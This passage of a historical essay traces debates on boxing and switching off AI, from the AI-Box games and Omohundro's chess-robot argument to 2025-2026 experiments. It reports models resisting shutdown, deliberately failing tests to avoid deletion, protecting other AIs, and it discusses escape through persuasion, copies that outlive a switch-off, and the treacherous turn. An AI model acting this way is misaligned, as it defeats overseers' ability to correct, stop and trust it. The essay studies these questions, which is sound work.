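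The ban on offering "real-world considerations" might exclude this argument, but Yudkowsky's examples are bribes and threats. He later said that he had used no clever trick and had "just" done it "the hard way". If so, the games are better evidence about persuasion, but outsiders have to rely on the players' accounts.

Some people doubted that the games had happened at all. Byzantine Laser started a forum thread called *The AI Box Experiment*, in which a scientist posting as gambler1650 suggested that the gatekeepers might be invented or might have agreed to pretend. Another poster, Arenamontanus, replied that he knew some of the people involved and thought them very sincere. A hoax seems unlikely, since McFadzean was well known on the list and Yudkowsky later volunteered that he had lost some games. Arenamontanus still wanted somebody to do the experiment properly and publish it with transcripts,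 removing sensitive passages if necessary, so that academics could cite it "as anything but an anecdote".

Yudkowsky had already described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" in his rules, which leave readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence. His two later losses make it unlikely that he had anything like a root password, since that would have worked on everybody.

### Finney asks how committed the gatekeepers were

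Hal Finney wrote on 8 July that he would never have believed that people who seemed firmly committed could change their minds in two hours. He wondered whether they had been committed at all, and asked why they wanted to keep the AI in the box and what they imagined would happen if they let it out. He suggested that before each game, other people should question the gatekeeper in public and offer him reasons to hold firm. Readers of the transcript could then judge how strongly the gatekeeper believed that the AI must stay inside, and would be more impressed if he changed his mind.

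This would let outsiders examine the gatekeeper's commitment without revealing how the AI player overcame it, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's secrecy rule. It would also give the gatekeeper more to lose, because he would be embarrassed to tell his friends that he had released the AI two hours after explaining to them why doing so would kill everyone. That embarrassment would be a small substitute for the fear a real gatekeeper should feel.

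Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point", promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game, and added it to his page of rules. He didn't mention any such questioning when he later described the three further games.

However, the lack of real consequences doesn't always favour the AI. Although the gatekeeper in a game risks nobody's life by opening the box, he doesn't save anyone either. A real AI could cure a patient whom the gatekeeper had met, then offer to cure a million more. Under the game's rules, the AI's cure for cancer works, but the gatekeeper knows that nobody has recovered. It is unclear whether real stakes would make people more cautious or more tempted, but it probably depends on whether they can already see the benefits.

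### Sandberg's committee

A few hours after Finney's proposal, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who ran role-playing games, suggested playing out the scenario with a fuller setting that would give people reasons to keep the AI in, and adding an audience, a committee of gatekeepers, or both. The humans could sit together in one room while the AI communicated through a computer. He thought the AI might win too easily against his own gaming group, which had just accepted a proposal from a superhuman character with a bad reputation.

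Yudkowsky said he would be interested in the results but warned that role-playing was different from his experiment. He wrote that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, but if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance in his experiment, "that would have been a fair answer to the question". Sandberg replied that good role-playing doesn't need winners and that the purpose was to understand the situation. He would let the AI give people computer code and suggest that they run it, but they could examine it first, for years if necessary. Sandberg's version would therefore have tested Brown's worry about gifts from the AI, which Yudkowsky's rules excluded.

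Yudkowsky's reply didn't discuss the committee, and his standard rules forbid one. The idea got little further attention on the lists. But his page includes several committee games as possible future tests, with a warning that he didn't have time to play them. These variants differ greatly in how well they would protect people. In the table, an AI has the same chance of persuading each of three gatekeepers, independently of the others.

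| Who can release the AI | If it persuades each person 60% of the time | If it persuades each person 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A single gatekeeper | 60% | 20% |
| All three together | 22% | 1% |
| Any two of the three | 65% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 94% | 49% |

A committee that must agree unanimously to release the AI is much safer than one gatekeeper. A committee that decides by majority is slightly less safe than one gatekeeper if the AI usually persuades individuals, because two persuaded members can outvote a resistant one. The last row corresponds to one of Yudkowsky's variants, in which every member is physically able to release the AI but has no right to do so alone. An organisation with that arrangement would be safer with one gatekeeper than with three.

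The calculation probably overstates the protection gained by requiring a committee to be unanimous, since an argument that persuades one member may persuade another, and persuaded members may help persuade the rest. But members can also expose an AI that tells each of them a different story. Arenamontanus made a related point about prisons. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way, because a guard can't free them on his own authority and the prison can punish a guard who tries. Yudkowsky's rule that the gatekeeper has sole authority removes this protection. The rule is fair for testing someone who says he could never be persuaded, but it doesn't represent a careful laboratory well.

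### Could the AI have learned enough inside the box?

Colin Hales, an Australian member, doubted that Yudkowsky's scenario could arise. On 7 July he compared a boxed AI to someone learning the piano by correspondence, without fingers, ears or a keyboard. He thought an AI could understand human behaviour only by living in the world, so one that had grown up in a box wouldn't understand its jailer well enough to talk its way out. An AI that did understand its jailer must have developed outside the box, and so would already be free.

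Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to propose a bigger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or training the AI outside and then locking it up. He thought none of this would matter if he could clearly show that humans couldn't keep the AI in. Hales was unmoved, and later that day he added that isolation would teach an AI the lessons of deprivation, which he called "a recipe to construct an AI worth fearing". He wanted AIs to live in the open from the first day and learn to be nice from people who were nice to them, though he admitted that everyone would die if this failed.

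Language models have since undermined the first part of his argument. They learn mainly from written records rather than from interacting with people, yet they learn enough about people to persuade them. Engineers can also give a model a vast library without connecting it to the outside world, so an AI can learn about people while confined.

Hales's point about isolation has held up better. An AI that learned about people only from its guards might well learn the wrong things. But this is an argument about how to raise an AI. A project could raise one among good people and still confine it afterwards until there was reason to trust it.

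### Would a superintelligence do better?

The results matter mainly because they suggest that a superintelligence should win more of these games than Yudkowsky, who won some of his. If a person can persuade a gatekeeper in two hours, a mind better at persuasion in every respect should have at least as good a chance with the same gatekeeper under the same rules.

The comparison holds only while the rules stay the same. An AI's greater intelligence isn't enough to predict what would happen with a unanimous committee, a working off switch or a keeper chosen for being stubborn. A laboratory that made all these changes would be much harder to escape, and a superintelligence might or might not be clever enough to overcome them. The games provide a rough lower limit for one badly designed box, and even that limit is uncertain because there were only five games.

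A real AI might also have far more than two hours. If each conversation independently carried a 5% chance of release, the AI would have about a 95% chance of getting out within 60 conversations. The conversations wouldn't be fully independent, because a keeper who has refused 59 times is probably harder to persuade than the average person. But the AI would learn something about him each time, and the laboratory would occasionally replace him.

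Yudkowsky's losses don't show that a box would hold a superintelligence, since a better player might have won those games. This makes his remark to Sandberg puzzling, because supporters of boxing were arguing about a superhuman AI, and if a human player had no chance of winning, that would only answer a question about human players. Still, anyone who would have become more worried about boxes if Yudkowsky had won all five games should be slightly less worried because he lost two.

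### Later games and measurements of persuasion

Other people continued to play. In 2013, Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as a gatekeeper and one as the AI. In the second game, Tuxedage persuaded SoundLogic to release the AI, and a third person read the transcript and confirmed that both had followed the rules. Tuxedage had tightened these rules to stop gatekeepers from doing other things during the game or answering every message with "k". By the end of that year, Tuxedage had won three games and lost three.

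SoundLogic had volunteered out of curiosity about what argument could work. Curiosity is a natural reason to play, but it is a bad quality in a guard because a curious gatekeeper wants to hear more. After thinking about the decision once the game was over, SoundLogic no longer agreed with it and described it as something like a temporary "phase". A real laboratory could guard against this by requiring its staff to spend a week away from the AI before releasing it. A gatekeeper in the game can't try this, because Yudkowsky's rules let the AI skip ahead a week.

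Tuxedage thought that the gatekeeper should win by default and that exceptions were rare. In Tuxedage's experience, the AI player needed a prepared script, a fast pace and a good deal of emotional manipulation. Despite the many games people had played, Tuxedage at first knew of no other successful AI players except Yudkowsky. A commenter then recalled, from what they called an extremely fallible memory, an older series in which all but one of the gatekeepers had released the AI. In the more recent *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, another gatekeeper describes giving in. People are more likely to write about a surprising release than about a two-hour game in which the gatekeeper kept refusing, so nobody can work out a success rate by counting such reports.

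Researchers can now measure how persuasive AI systems are. In the 2025 quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, a language model was more persuasive than paid humans. This supports the assumption that a machine could play the AI's role better than a typical human player, although the paid persuaders weren't specialists like Yudkowsky. The task was also very different, because people taking a quiz want advice and have no reason to refuse it on principle, while a gatekeeper has already decided to refuse one particular request.

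The 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured changes in belief, not decisions. A gatekeeper who starts out almost certain that the AI is dangerous could shift by about 14 points out of 100, as the average participant did, and still refuse to let it out. But that average could include a few people who changed their minds completely, and an AI with many possible gatekeepers might need to persuade only one.

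A closer test would have a language model play the AI against several hundred people, pay them well to hold out, and publish the conversations. Researchers could question some gatekeepers in public beforehand, as Finney suggested, and put others on Sandberg's committees. They could also vary the payment to separate the effect of the stakes from that of who volunteers. Yudkowsky couldn't have done this in 2002, when each game needed a person willing to spend hours trying to break down another's resolve.

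## 2003 to 2009: why an AI with a goal would resist being switched off

In 2003 Bostrom, by then at Oxford, wrote in an academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that even a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer, with only a text interface, might persuade its handlers to release it. He said there was "some preliminary experimental evidence" for this, citing Yudkowsky's web page about his AI-Box games, which Yudkowsky had called anecdotal a year earlier. Bostrom also cited Vinge, Drexler, Moravec and the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay that Hanson had organised.

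Over the next six years, much of the argument about control moved from list posts to papers, blogs and personal websites. The most important addition was an explanation of why an AI with a harmless goal would resist being switched off.

### Bostrom on choosing an AI's motives

Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be able to stop anyone from interfering with its top goal, so its designers should choose a good one. He proposed friendliness, and thought it should benefit all humans and probably many other sentient creatures. His example of a bad goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. An AI with that goal would turn the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

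Bostrom repeated the argument about stable values that he had put to Yudkowsky in 1999. This time he added a comparison to friendship, saying that someone who wants to become a person who will hurt you is not your friend. He noted that people may have no single top goal, because their drives compete, and he recommended building a superintelligence that does have one.

This advice is risky because the paperclip AI has the same structure Bostrom recommended. As a partial remedy, he suggested having the AI help people work out what they really meant by a request, which was similar to Yudkowsky's 2001 design.

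Bostrom's paper concentrates on what people do before a superintelligence is running, and it doesn't discuss an off switch. A switch would be useless after that point if the superintelligence could block any interference. Bostrom concluded that people should build a superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, partly because it could protect them from nanotechnology.

### Omohundro's chess robot

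In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AIs with harmless goals may still do harm. He posted the paper on his blog in November 2007. It appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, which Goertzel co-edited, and Omohundro gave a ten-minute version in Memphis on 3 March 2008.

In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. His example is a robot that plays chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess, so by its own standards any action that lets people turn it off is very bad, and it will try to stop them. He also expects it to copy itself to other machines and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing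 chess".

The robot protects its power supply, as it protects its king, because losing either one ends the game. It doesn't need to hate people or fear death to do this. That makes the argument harder to dismiss than Brown's picture of an AI that resents its slavery, since a designer can't answer it by leaving resentment out of the AI.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea, while members of some early audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

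A little arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Suppose the robot expects to win *N* more games, there is a chance *p* that people will shut it down before it plays any of them, and disabling the switch would cost it *c* wins. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects (1 − *p*)*N* wins, and if it disables the switch, it expects *N* − *c*. So by disabling the switch it gains

$$pN - c$$

In a hypothetical example, the robot would win 100 games if it stayed on, but there is a 10% chance that it will be switched off before it wins any. Disabling the switch would mean one fewer win but remove that risk, raising the expected number of wins from 90 to 99.

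This result depends on four assumptions. The robot must have a goal that lasts beyond the present game. It must plan ahead rather than just pick the next move. It must know that the switch exists and how to disable it, and it must place no value on obeying people. Changing the first or last assumption can reverse the result.

| Robot | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it disables the switch |
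|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 99 |
| Expects only 5 more wins | 4.5 | 4 |
| Counts disobedience as a loss of 20 wins | 90 | 79 |
| Counts disobedience as a loss of 20 wins, but expects 1,000 | 900 | 979 |

The last row is worrying because a penalty for disobedience that works while a robot expects to achieve little can fail once it expects to achieve more, even if the penalty stays the same. Designers who want obedience to outweigh everything else therefore can't just add it to the total as one more quantity.

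The assumption about knowledge rules out ordinary chess programs. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a research project at Utrecht, argues that a chess program searches only among chess moves, so its goal has no meaning outside the game. More computing power will never lead it to consider that it could be unplugged. This is true of such programs, but Omohundro was describing a machine that chooses among actions in the world, which might include moving its power cable.

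The assumption about obedience is more doubtful. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that even if staying on would help an AI with one of its goals, it may have others, including respect for what people want. He adds that a request to shut down is evidence that people think something has gone badly wrong, and that an AI that cares about them should take this as a reason to stop.

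Omohundro's robot would draw the opposite conclusion from the same request. If the request raises the chance of shutdown from 10% to 90%, the gain from disabling the switch rises from 9 wins to 89. A real AI's response would depend on its goals, so it can't be predicted from the arithmetic alone. Omohundro called these drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

### Tyler asks what counts as "off"

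Tim Tyler said in his talk *Stopping Superintelligence* that engineers could build a superintelligence that doesn't mind being switched off. The talk is undated, but it includes clips of a lecture by Omohundro on the subject, so it is probably from 2008 or later.

Omohundro had worried that a machine that is supposed to switch itself off might keep running if it had even a slight doubt about whether it should stop, because it would lose so much by stopping wrongly. Tyler replied that the designers decide how much it would lose, and can make the value of being off always equal the expected value of staying on. If the chess robot scored a shutdown as highly as the 100 wins it was expecting, it would expect a score of 100 if it left the switch alone and only 99 if it disabled it.

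This is a neat solution, but it makes the robot indifferent to the switch. The robot would remove the switch if saving a little weight won it one extra game.

Tyler thought it was harder to specify what people have to switch off. An AI may build other machines or subcontract work to people and companies. Its owners might turn it off and then face "an army of its minions and hired help", all still doing the job. The AI also has a reason to spread its work around beforehand, because this protects the job against the loss of any one computer.

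An AI like this might not resist being switched off if copies of it can pursue its goal elsewhere. Suppose 95 of the chess robot's 100 expected wins will come from copies on rented computers. A 10% chance of losing the other five lowers its expected total by only half a win, so it won't give up a whole win to disable its switch. If its owners then press the button, the robot will stop, and they may think they have solved the problem even though the copies are still running.

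The word "off" is ambiguous too. If it means taking no action after a certain date, the AI might destroy itself to make sure of this, perhaps with a nuclear bomb. The designers must also decide whether the AI should care about what happens after that date. If it does, it may arrange for helpers to carry on, and if not, it may leave its waste for people to deal with.

Tyler suggested a quiet period before each shutdown, when the AI would score well only by stopping its usual work and telling its contractors to stop. He also proposed that the AI treat the machines it builds as parts of itself and keep track of everyone it hires, and that people regularly switch it off and inspect it. He thought these steps would be "pretty effective", though not completely safe. The steps rely on the AI keeping an honest list of its helpers, and a contractor who is making money may not want to stop.

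### Berglas asks who may turn it off

Anthony Berglas's essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008) has a section on the suggestion that people could just turn a threatening computer off. He dated the first version 2008 and the ninth draft January 2012, so some of the surviving wording may be later than the debates of 2008.

His first answer is that nobody can simply turn off a computer that belongs to another company or government. Such a machine doesn't need to resist, because the people who benefit from it control whether it is switched off. He mentions *A for Andromeda*, a story in which an intelligent computer designs missiles for the military and its creator isn't allowed to stop it. He adds that some of the scientists who developed the atomic bomb tried to stop it and couldn't.

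He also pointed out that criminals already ran programs on huge numbers of other people's computers, and that these networks were hard to eliminate even though the programs were stupid. Like Vinge and Yudkowsky, he expected a locked-up AI to manipulate its keepers. If that failed, he expected a less disciplined team to build one that escaped.

Berglas also gave a reason to expect self-preservation that doesn't depend on planning. Over time, only the intelligences that survived will be left. He called this "very tautological". The argument requires AIs to vary in how well they survive and to pass those differences on.

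His remedy was to limit the production of ever more powerful computers worldwide. Rogers had proposed in 2000 that developers restrict their own AI's hardware, but the less disciplined team could ignore that. A worldwide limit would constrain that team, if governments could agree on it and enforce it.

### How much time would people have?

Even if an off switch works and its owner is willing to use it, someone has to press it in time. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008 bore on whether anyone could. Yudkowsky thought that one AI, by improving its own program, might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread through trade and copying, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

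Suppose people need 60 days to notice a problem, agree about it and shut an AI down. If its abilities double every month, it will be four times as capable by the end. If they double every two days, it will be about a billion times as capable, and people's original precautions will be out of date.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, people would have one machine to turn off and perhaps one afternoon to do it. In Hanson's, they would have more time, and other AIs of similar ability could help them. But there would also be more machines with more owners, so no single switch would be enough and Berglas's question about ownership would matter more.

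### Do language models resist shutdown?

Nobody could properly test Omohundro's prediction until language models could operate computers, because no earlier AI could both understand a shutdown notice and act in response.

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research began publishing tests in which models solved maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. Thorstad reports that the researchers tried thirteen models, and the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown had priority over any other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

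Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, suspected that the models were confused about which order to follow. They and their Google DeepMind team ran several versions of a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice partway through the problems | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
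| Clear statement that shutdown has priority | 100% |
| Same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates the model's resistance, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early. In 89% of the failures that remained after the advance instruction, the model's output raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive.

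Some readers objected in the comments. One argued that a model has already followed the reasoning they feared once it notices that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, even if a firmer instruction then overrides that reasoning. A defender of the post replied that an AI following a goal from its instructions is much less frightening than one with a lasting goal that nobody gave it.

Both sides have a point, and the results fit Omohundro's argument better than the dispute suggests. He never claimed the robot values survival for its own sake. When the model has finished its work, *N* is zero, so it gains nothing by staying on, and it complied every time. The clear statement of priority gives obedience a value, which it did not have for the chess robot. A follower of Omohundro should be surprised that the researchers could add that value with only a few sentences of English.

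A perfect score in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a company that stopped a million AI agents a day would see about 3,000 failures a day.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) also tested the argument, by varying how much a forbidden action helped. Ten models were given seven routine computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a forbidden shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. They took it in 4 of 210 runs in the basic version, but in 37 of 210 when the approved procedure couldn't finish the job. Telling them that their existence was at stake made almost no difference. This supports the idea that the models take such shortcuts because they help with the task, although several of the shortcuts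 had nothing to do with avoiding being switched off.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more self-preservation. A simulated person asked each of 15 models to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion. The researchers counted self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Self-preservation blocked the right outcome in 24% of runs when the model faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when it faced restrictions instead. In a separate comparison, models deliberately failed a test in 24% of runs if a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% if it wouldn't.

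The definition of self-preservation is broad, however. It includes protesting and then complying, and handing the decision back to the human, which many employers would consider prudent. Much of what looks like self-preservation may be reluctance to throw away something useful. A coding agent asked to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. In another comparison, models resisted the removal of an ordinary tool more often than their own removal (64% against 51%).

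In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested models' advice instead of their actions. They showed a model the same performance figures twice, telling it once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement, and checked whether it argued for itself both times. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2% better, which made either recommendation easy to defend.

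A model may also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work and gave seven models a way to verify the sender. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often because they put the task first.

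Without the means of verification, failures on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. But when the researchers hid fake stop requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A stranger can easily sabotage a model that stops for everyone, so Goertzel's worry about the wrong master also applies to the off switch. A reliable way to identify the right person helps with both problems more than making models more obedient in general.

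Models have protected other AIs as well. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another AI it had a good history with, although their prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal. If finishing the task is the only motive, this is hard to reconcile with a Google DeepMind team's finding that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared without such language. Tyler's problem also takes a new form, because the machines that people need to switch off may include some that the AI neither built nor hired.

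### Drexler's AI that wants nothing

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) rejects the idea of an AI with a lasting goal. Keith Henson forwarded the essay to ExI chat, the successor to the Extropians' mailing list, on 21 November 2025. Drexler, whose 1986 book had been on the Extropians' reading list, argues that people expect intelligent things to protect themselves because every intelligence they knew came from evolution. All of an animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce. Engineers instead adjust an AI's parameters to make it better at tasks, and they don't score it on its own survival.

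Drexler replies to the chess robot example in a footnote, arguing that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. If he is right, the robot tries to win its current game and has no interest in the 100 wins that might follow. He proposed organising powerful AIs in the same way, with some drafting plans, people choosing among the plans, and other AIs carrying out tasks with limited authority and resources.

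He thought an AI might still try to preserve itself. Models learn from the writings of people who want to stay alive, and may imitate them. Some kinds of training, or commercial pressure, could also produce this behavior. He thought it would result from choices developers can change, rather than from intelligence itself.

The experiments partly support him, since a few sentences or a different model can change the rate enormously. But the models in the maths tests had no lasting goal either, and an unfinished list of problems was enough to make some of them avoid shutdown. An AI with a year-long assignment has the same incentive for the whole year, and customers will pay for AIs that can finish long assignments.

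Berglas and Drexler both argued from selection, but Berglas expected it to favour AIs that are good at surviving, while Drexler compared AIs to farm animals and dogs, which people bred to be useful and pleasant. An AI produced in that way may never tamper with its off switch, because its owners will be so reluctant to use it. Tyler had ended his talk with the same difficulty, that people would have a strong motive not to turn such machines off regularly "because of how useful they are".

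## Which later concepts came from these exchanges

Between 2010 and 2015, several academic papers and one widely read book gave names to ideas that list members had argued about years earlier. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote most of these works. The similarity between the ideas is not enough to show that the modern theory of AI risk came from the lists, because Good and Vinge had published some of the same points before the surviving archive begins.

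A stricter standard sorts the evidence into three grades. A *citation* means the later work refers to the exchange. A *restatement* means a participant in the exchange later published the same idea. A *resemblance* means only that the ideas are alike. Even a citation shows only that the later author knew about the exchange, and a participant who restates an idea may have got it from a book before posting it. The standard will also miss some influence, because academics seldom cite emails and search engines couldn't find the Extropians archive until 2012.

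| Later concept | In brief | Closest earlier statement | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakproof singularity (2010) | Develop AI in a simulated world that nothing can leave | Atkins's sealed site, 1998; talk of simulated worlds, 1999 | Citation of the AI-Box games |
| Oracle AI (2012) | Confine an AI and use it only to answer questions | Crocker, 1996 | Citation of the AI-Box games |
| Orthogonality thesis (2012) | High intelligence can go with almost any goal | Bostrom, 1998 | Restatement |
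| Instrumental convergence thesis (2012) | Some aims, such as survival, help with almost any goal | Bostrom, 1999; Clemmensen, 1998 | Restatement in part, resemblance in part |
| Capability control and motivation selection (2014) | Limit what an AI can do, or shape what it wants | Bostrom, 1998 | Restatement |
| Treacherous turn (2014) | An AI behaves well until it is too strong to correct | Yudkowsky, 1996 | Resemblance |
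| Corrigibility (2015) | An AI accepts correction and shutdown | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Restatement by a co-author |

Both citations are to Yudkowsky's web page about the games, not to a message on a list.

### Boxing becomes an academic subject

Boxing was a recognised position on the Extropians list well before the games. In December 1999 Yudkowsky could refer to "the AI-in-a-box faction" and expect readers to know whom he meant. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) proposed that people create the first AIs inside a simulated world and watch how they behave before giving them access to the real one. He called the ideal version, from which nothing could escape, the "leakproof singularity".

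He soon concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless. Anyone who looks at the simulation receives information from it, and an AI that nobody looks at is no use. If a superintelligence could also talk to its keepers, he expected it to work out exactly what to say to get released. He cites the AI-Box games here, and elsewhere he refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a much fuller discussion of an AI's values.

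Chalmers also wrote that most discussion of the subject since Good had taken place outside universities, including on internet forums and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. This is the clearest case in the table of a later concept coming from the lists, but it covers only part of his proposal. In the games, a keeper read text. Chalmers relied less on the lists for the idea of a simulated world, since he had published work in 2005 on the possibility that people already live in one.

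He also thought that people would have to stop information from leaking in, because an AI that had read human texts could easily model human psychology. In effect, he recommended keeping an AI as ignorant of people as Colin Hales had expected a boxed one to be. Companies that train language models on human writing cannot keep them ignorant in this way.

Chalmers thought that switching off a simulation full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing it down instead. This would reverse Vinge's story of the locked house, in which the prisoner thinks faster than its captors. An AI slowed to a thousandth of human speed would do less than nine hours of human-speed thinking in a year. Chalmers expected confinement to help with early AIs but to fail with a superintelligence. Bostrom had expected the same in a February 1999 message that Yudkowsky quoted.

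An *oracle AI* is one that people confine and use only to answer questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discuss how to control and use one. They cite the AI-Box games and thank Yudkowsky and Hanson for their help. Sandberg had suggested a committee of gatekeepers on the Extropians list ten years earlier, and Bostrom had been posting there since 1996. This is good evidence that these authors knew the arguments on the lists.

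It is less clear that the idea of an oracle AI came from the lists. Crocker's boxed AI of 1996 is close to an oracle, but he would have let it out once he trusted it, while an oracle's owners plan to keep it in and use its answers. Drexler's idea of using confined superhuman devices, which Vinge had reported in 1993, is closer. List members mainly contributed reasons such confinement might fail, such as Brown's warning about what might come out of the vault.

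### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defined a *final goal* as something an agent pursues for its own sake. Its *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island.

He had made the central point in December 1998, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in order to reject it. At the time he conceded that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but by 2012 he no longer needed this concession. He argued that even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them will act on them, an AI could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. This directly answers the young Yudkowsky's view that Powers would discover the right goal and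 adopt it.

This restates the original in a stronger form. But Bostrom compared his thesis to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. As a philosopher at the London School of Economics, Bostrom did not need the list to learn about Hume, but it gave him an opponent who believed the opposite and was planning to build an AI on that basis.

Armstrong pointed out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent whose goal is to become stupid will not stay clever for long. He therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to handle. He argued that anyone who denies the remaining thesis must believe that, for some goal, even a determined society with a million years and huge resources could never build an effective AI,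 which is hard to believe. This argument establishes only that such AIs are possible, and Armstrong acknowledged that real designers would aim at a much narrower range of goals. He thought the thesis worth defending because a surprising number of people still argued that a sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, years after Yudkowsky had given up the idea.

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea.

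The idea that an agent will try to keep its goals is an exception, because Bostrom had argued for it long before Omohundro's paper. In 2012 he exempted an agent whose goals other people can see, since it might change its goals to win their trust. This is probably the "mind-scan" case he had exempted in March 1999, which suggests he was working from his old argument.

Clemmensen argued in December 1998, before Bostrom did, that almost any agent would want more intelligence. Bostrom had been posting about AI and morality on the same list a week earlier, so he could easily have read the argument. But the reasoning is so short that two people could reach it separately, and the resemblance doesn't show that Bostrom got it from Clemmensen. Bostrom was also more careful. He noted that intelligence has disadvantages, and gave the example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once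 it has found a rock to live on. He cites one extropian writer, Alexander Chislenko, but only about software minds that swap their parts.

### Control, motives and the treacherous turn

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes its goals. Boxes and off switches are forms of capability control.

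On 8 December 1998 another member, John Clark, objected that hard-wiring an AI might drive it insane and that nobody could outsmart a far more intelligent mind. Bostrom replied that the trick was to choose its values wisely instead of coercing it. "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police," he wrote. The day before, Bostrom had told Yudkowsky that he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on how to control a superintelligence, so he was already treating control as a research topic more than fifteen years before the book came out.

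Bostrom's posts express his preference for good motives, but they don't clearly classify ways of controlling an AI. Chalmers published a classification in 2010, dividing internal constraints on an AI's design from external constraints on its relations with people. His boundary differs slightly from the one in Bostrom's book, because he counted limits on an AI's abilities as internal. Bostrom cited Chalmers's paper in 2012, so the book's classification may have come as much from Chalmers as from the list.

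Bostrom's book also introduced the *treacherous turn*. A weak AI with bad goals behaves well because people would otherwise correct it, and stops once they no longer can. Its good behaviour in a test is therefore poor evidence of its goals. On 31 December 1996 Yudkowsky had written that a keeper would probably be less likely to free a friendly Power than an evil one, "because the evil one could lie". Earlier that year Bostrom had imagined a very fast AI that appeared perfectly decent while it steered society. Both described deception, but neither described the AI changing its behaviour as it gained strength.

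When Hanson proposed in 1998 that people test AIs and release the moral ones, Yudkowsky replied that AIs weak enough to test were too weak to matter. The later concept of the treacherous turn would have been a better objection, because it explains why testing weak AIs reveals little about strong ones. Ryan's 1977 novel about a program that fakes its own death is closer to that concept than either post.

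### Could the ideas have come from somewhere else?

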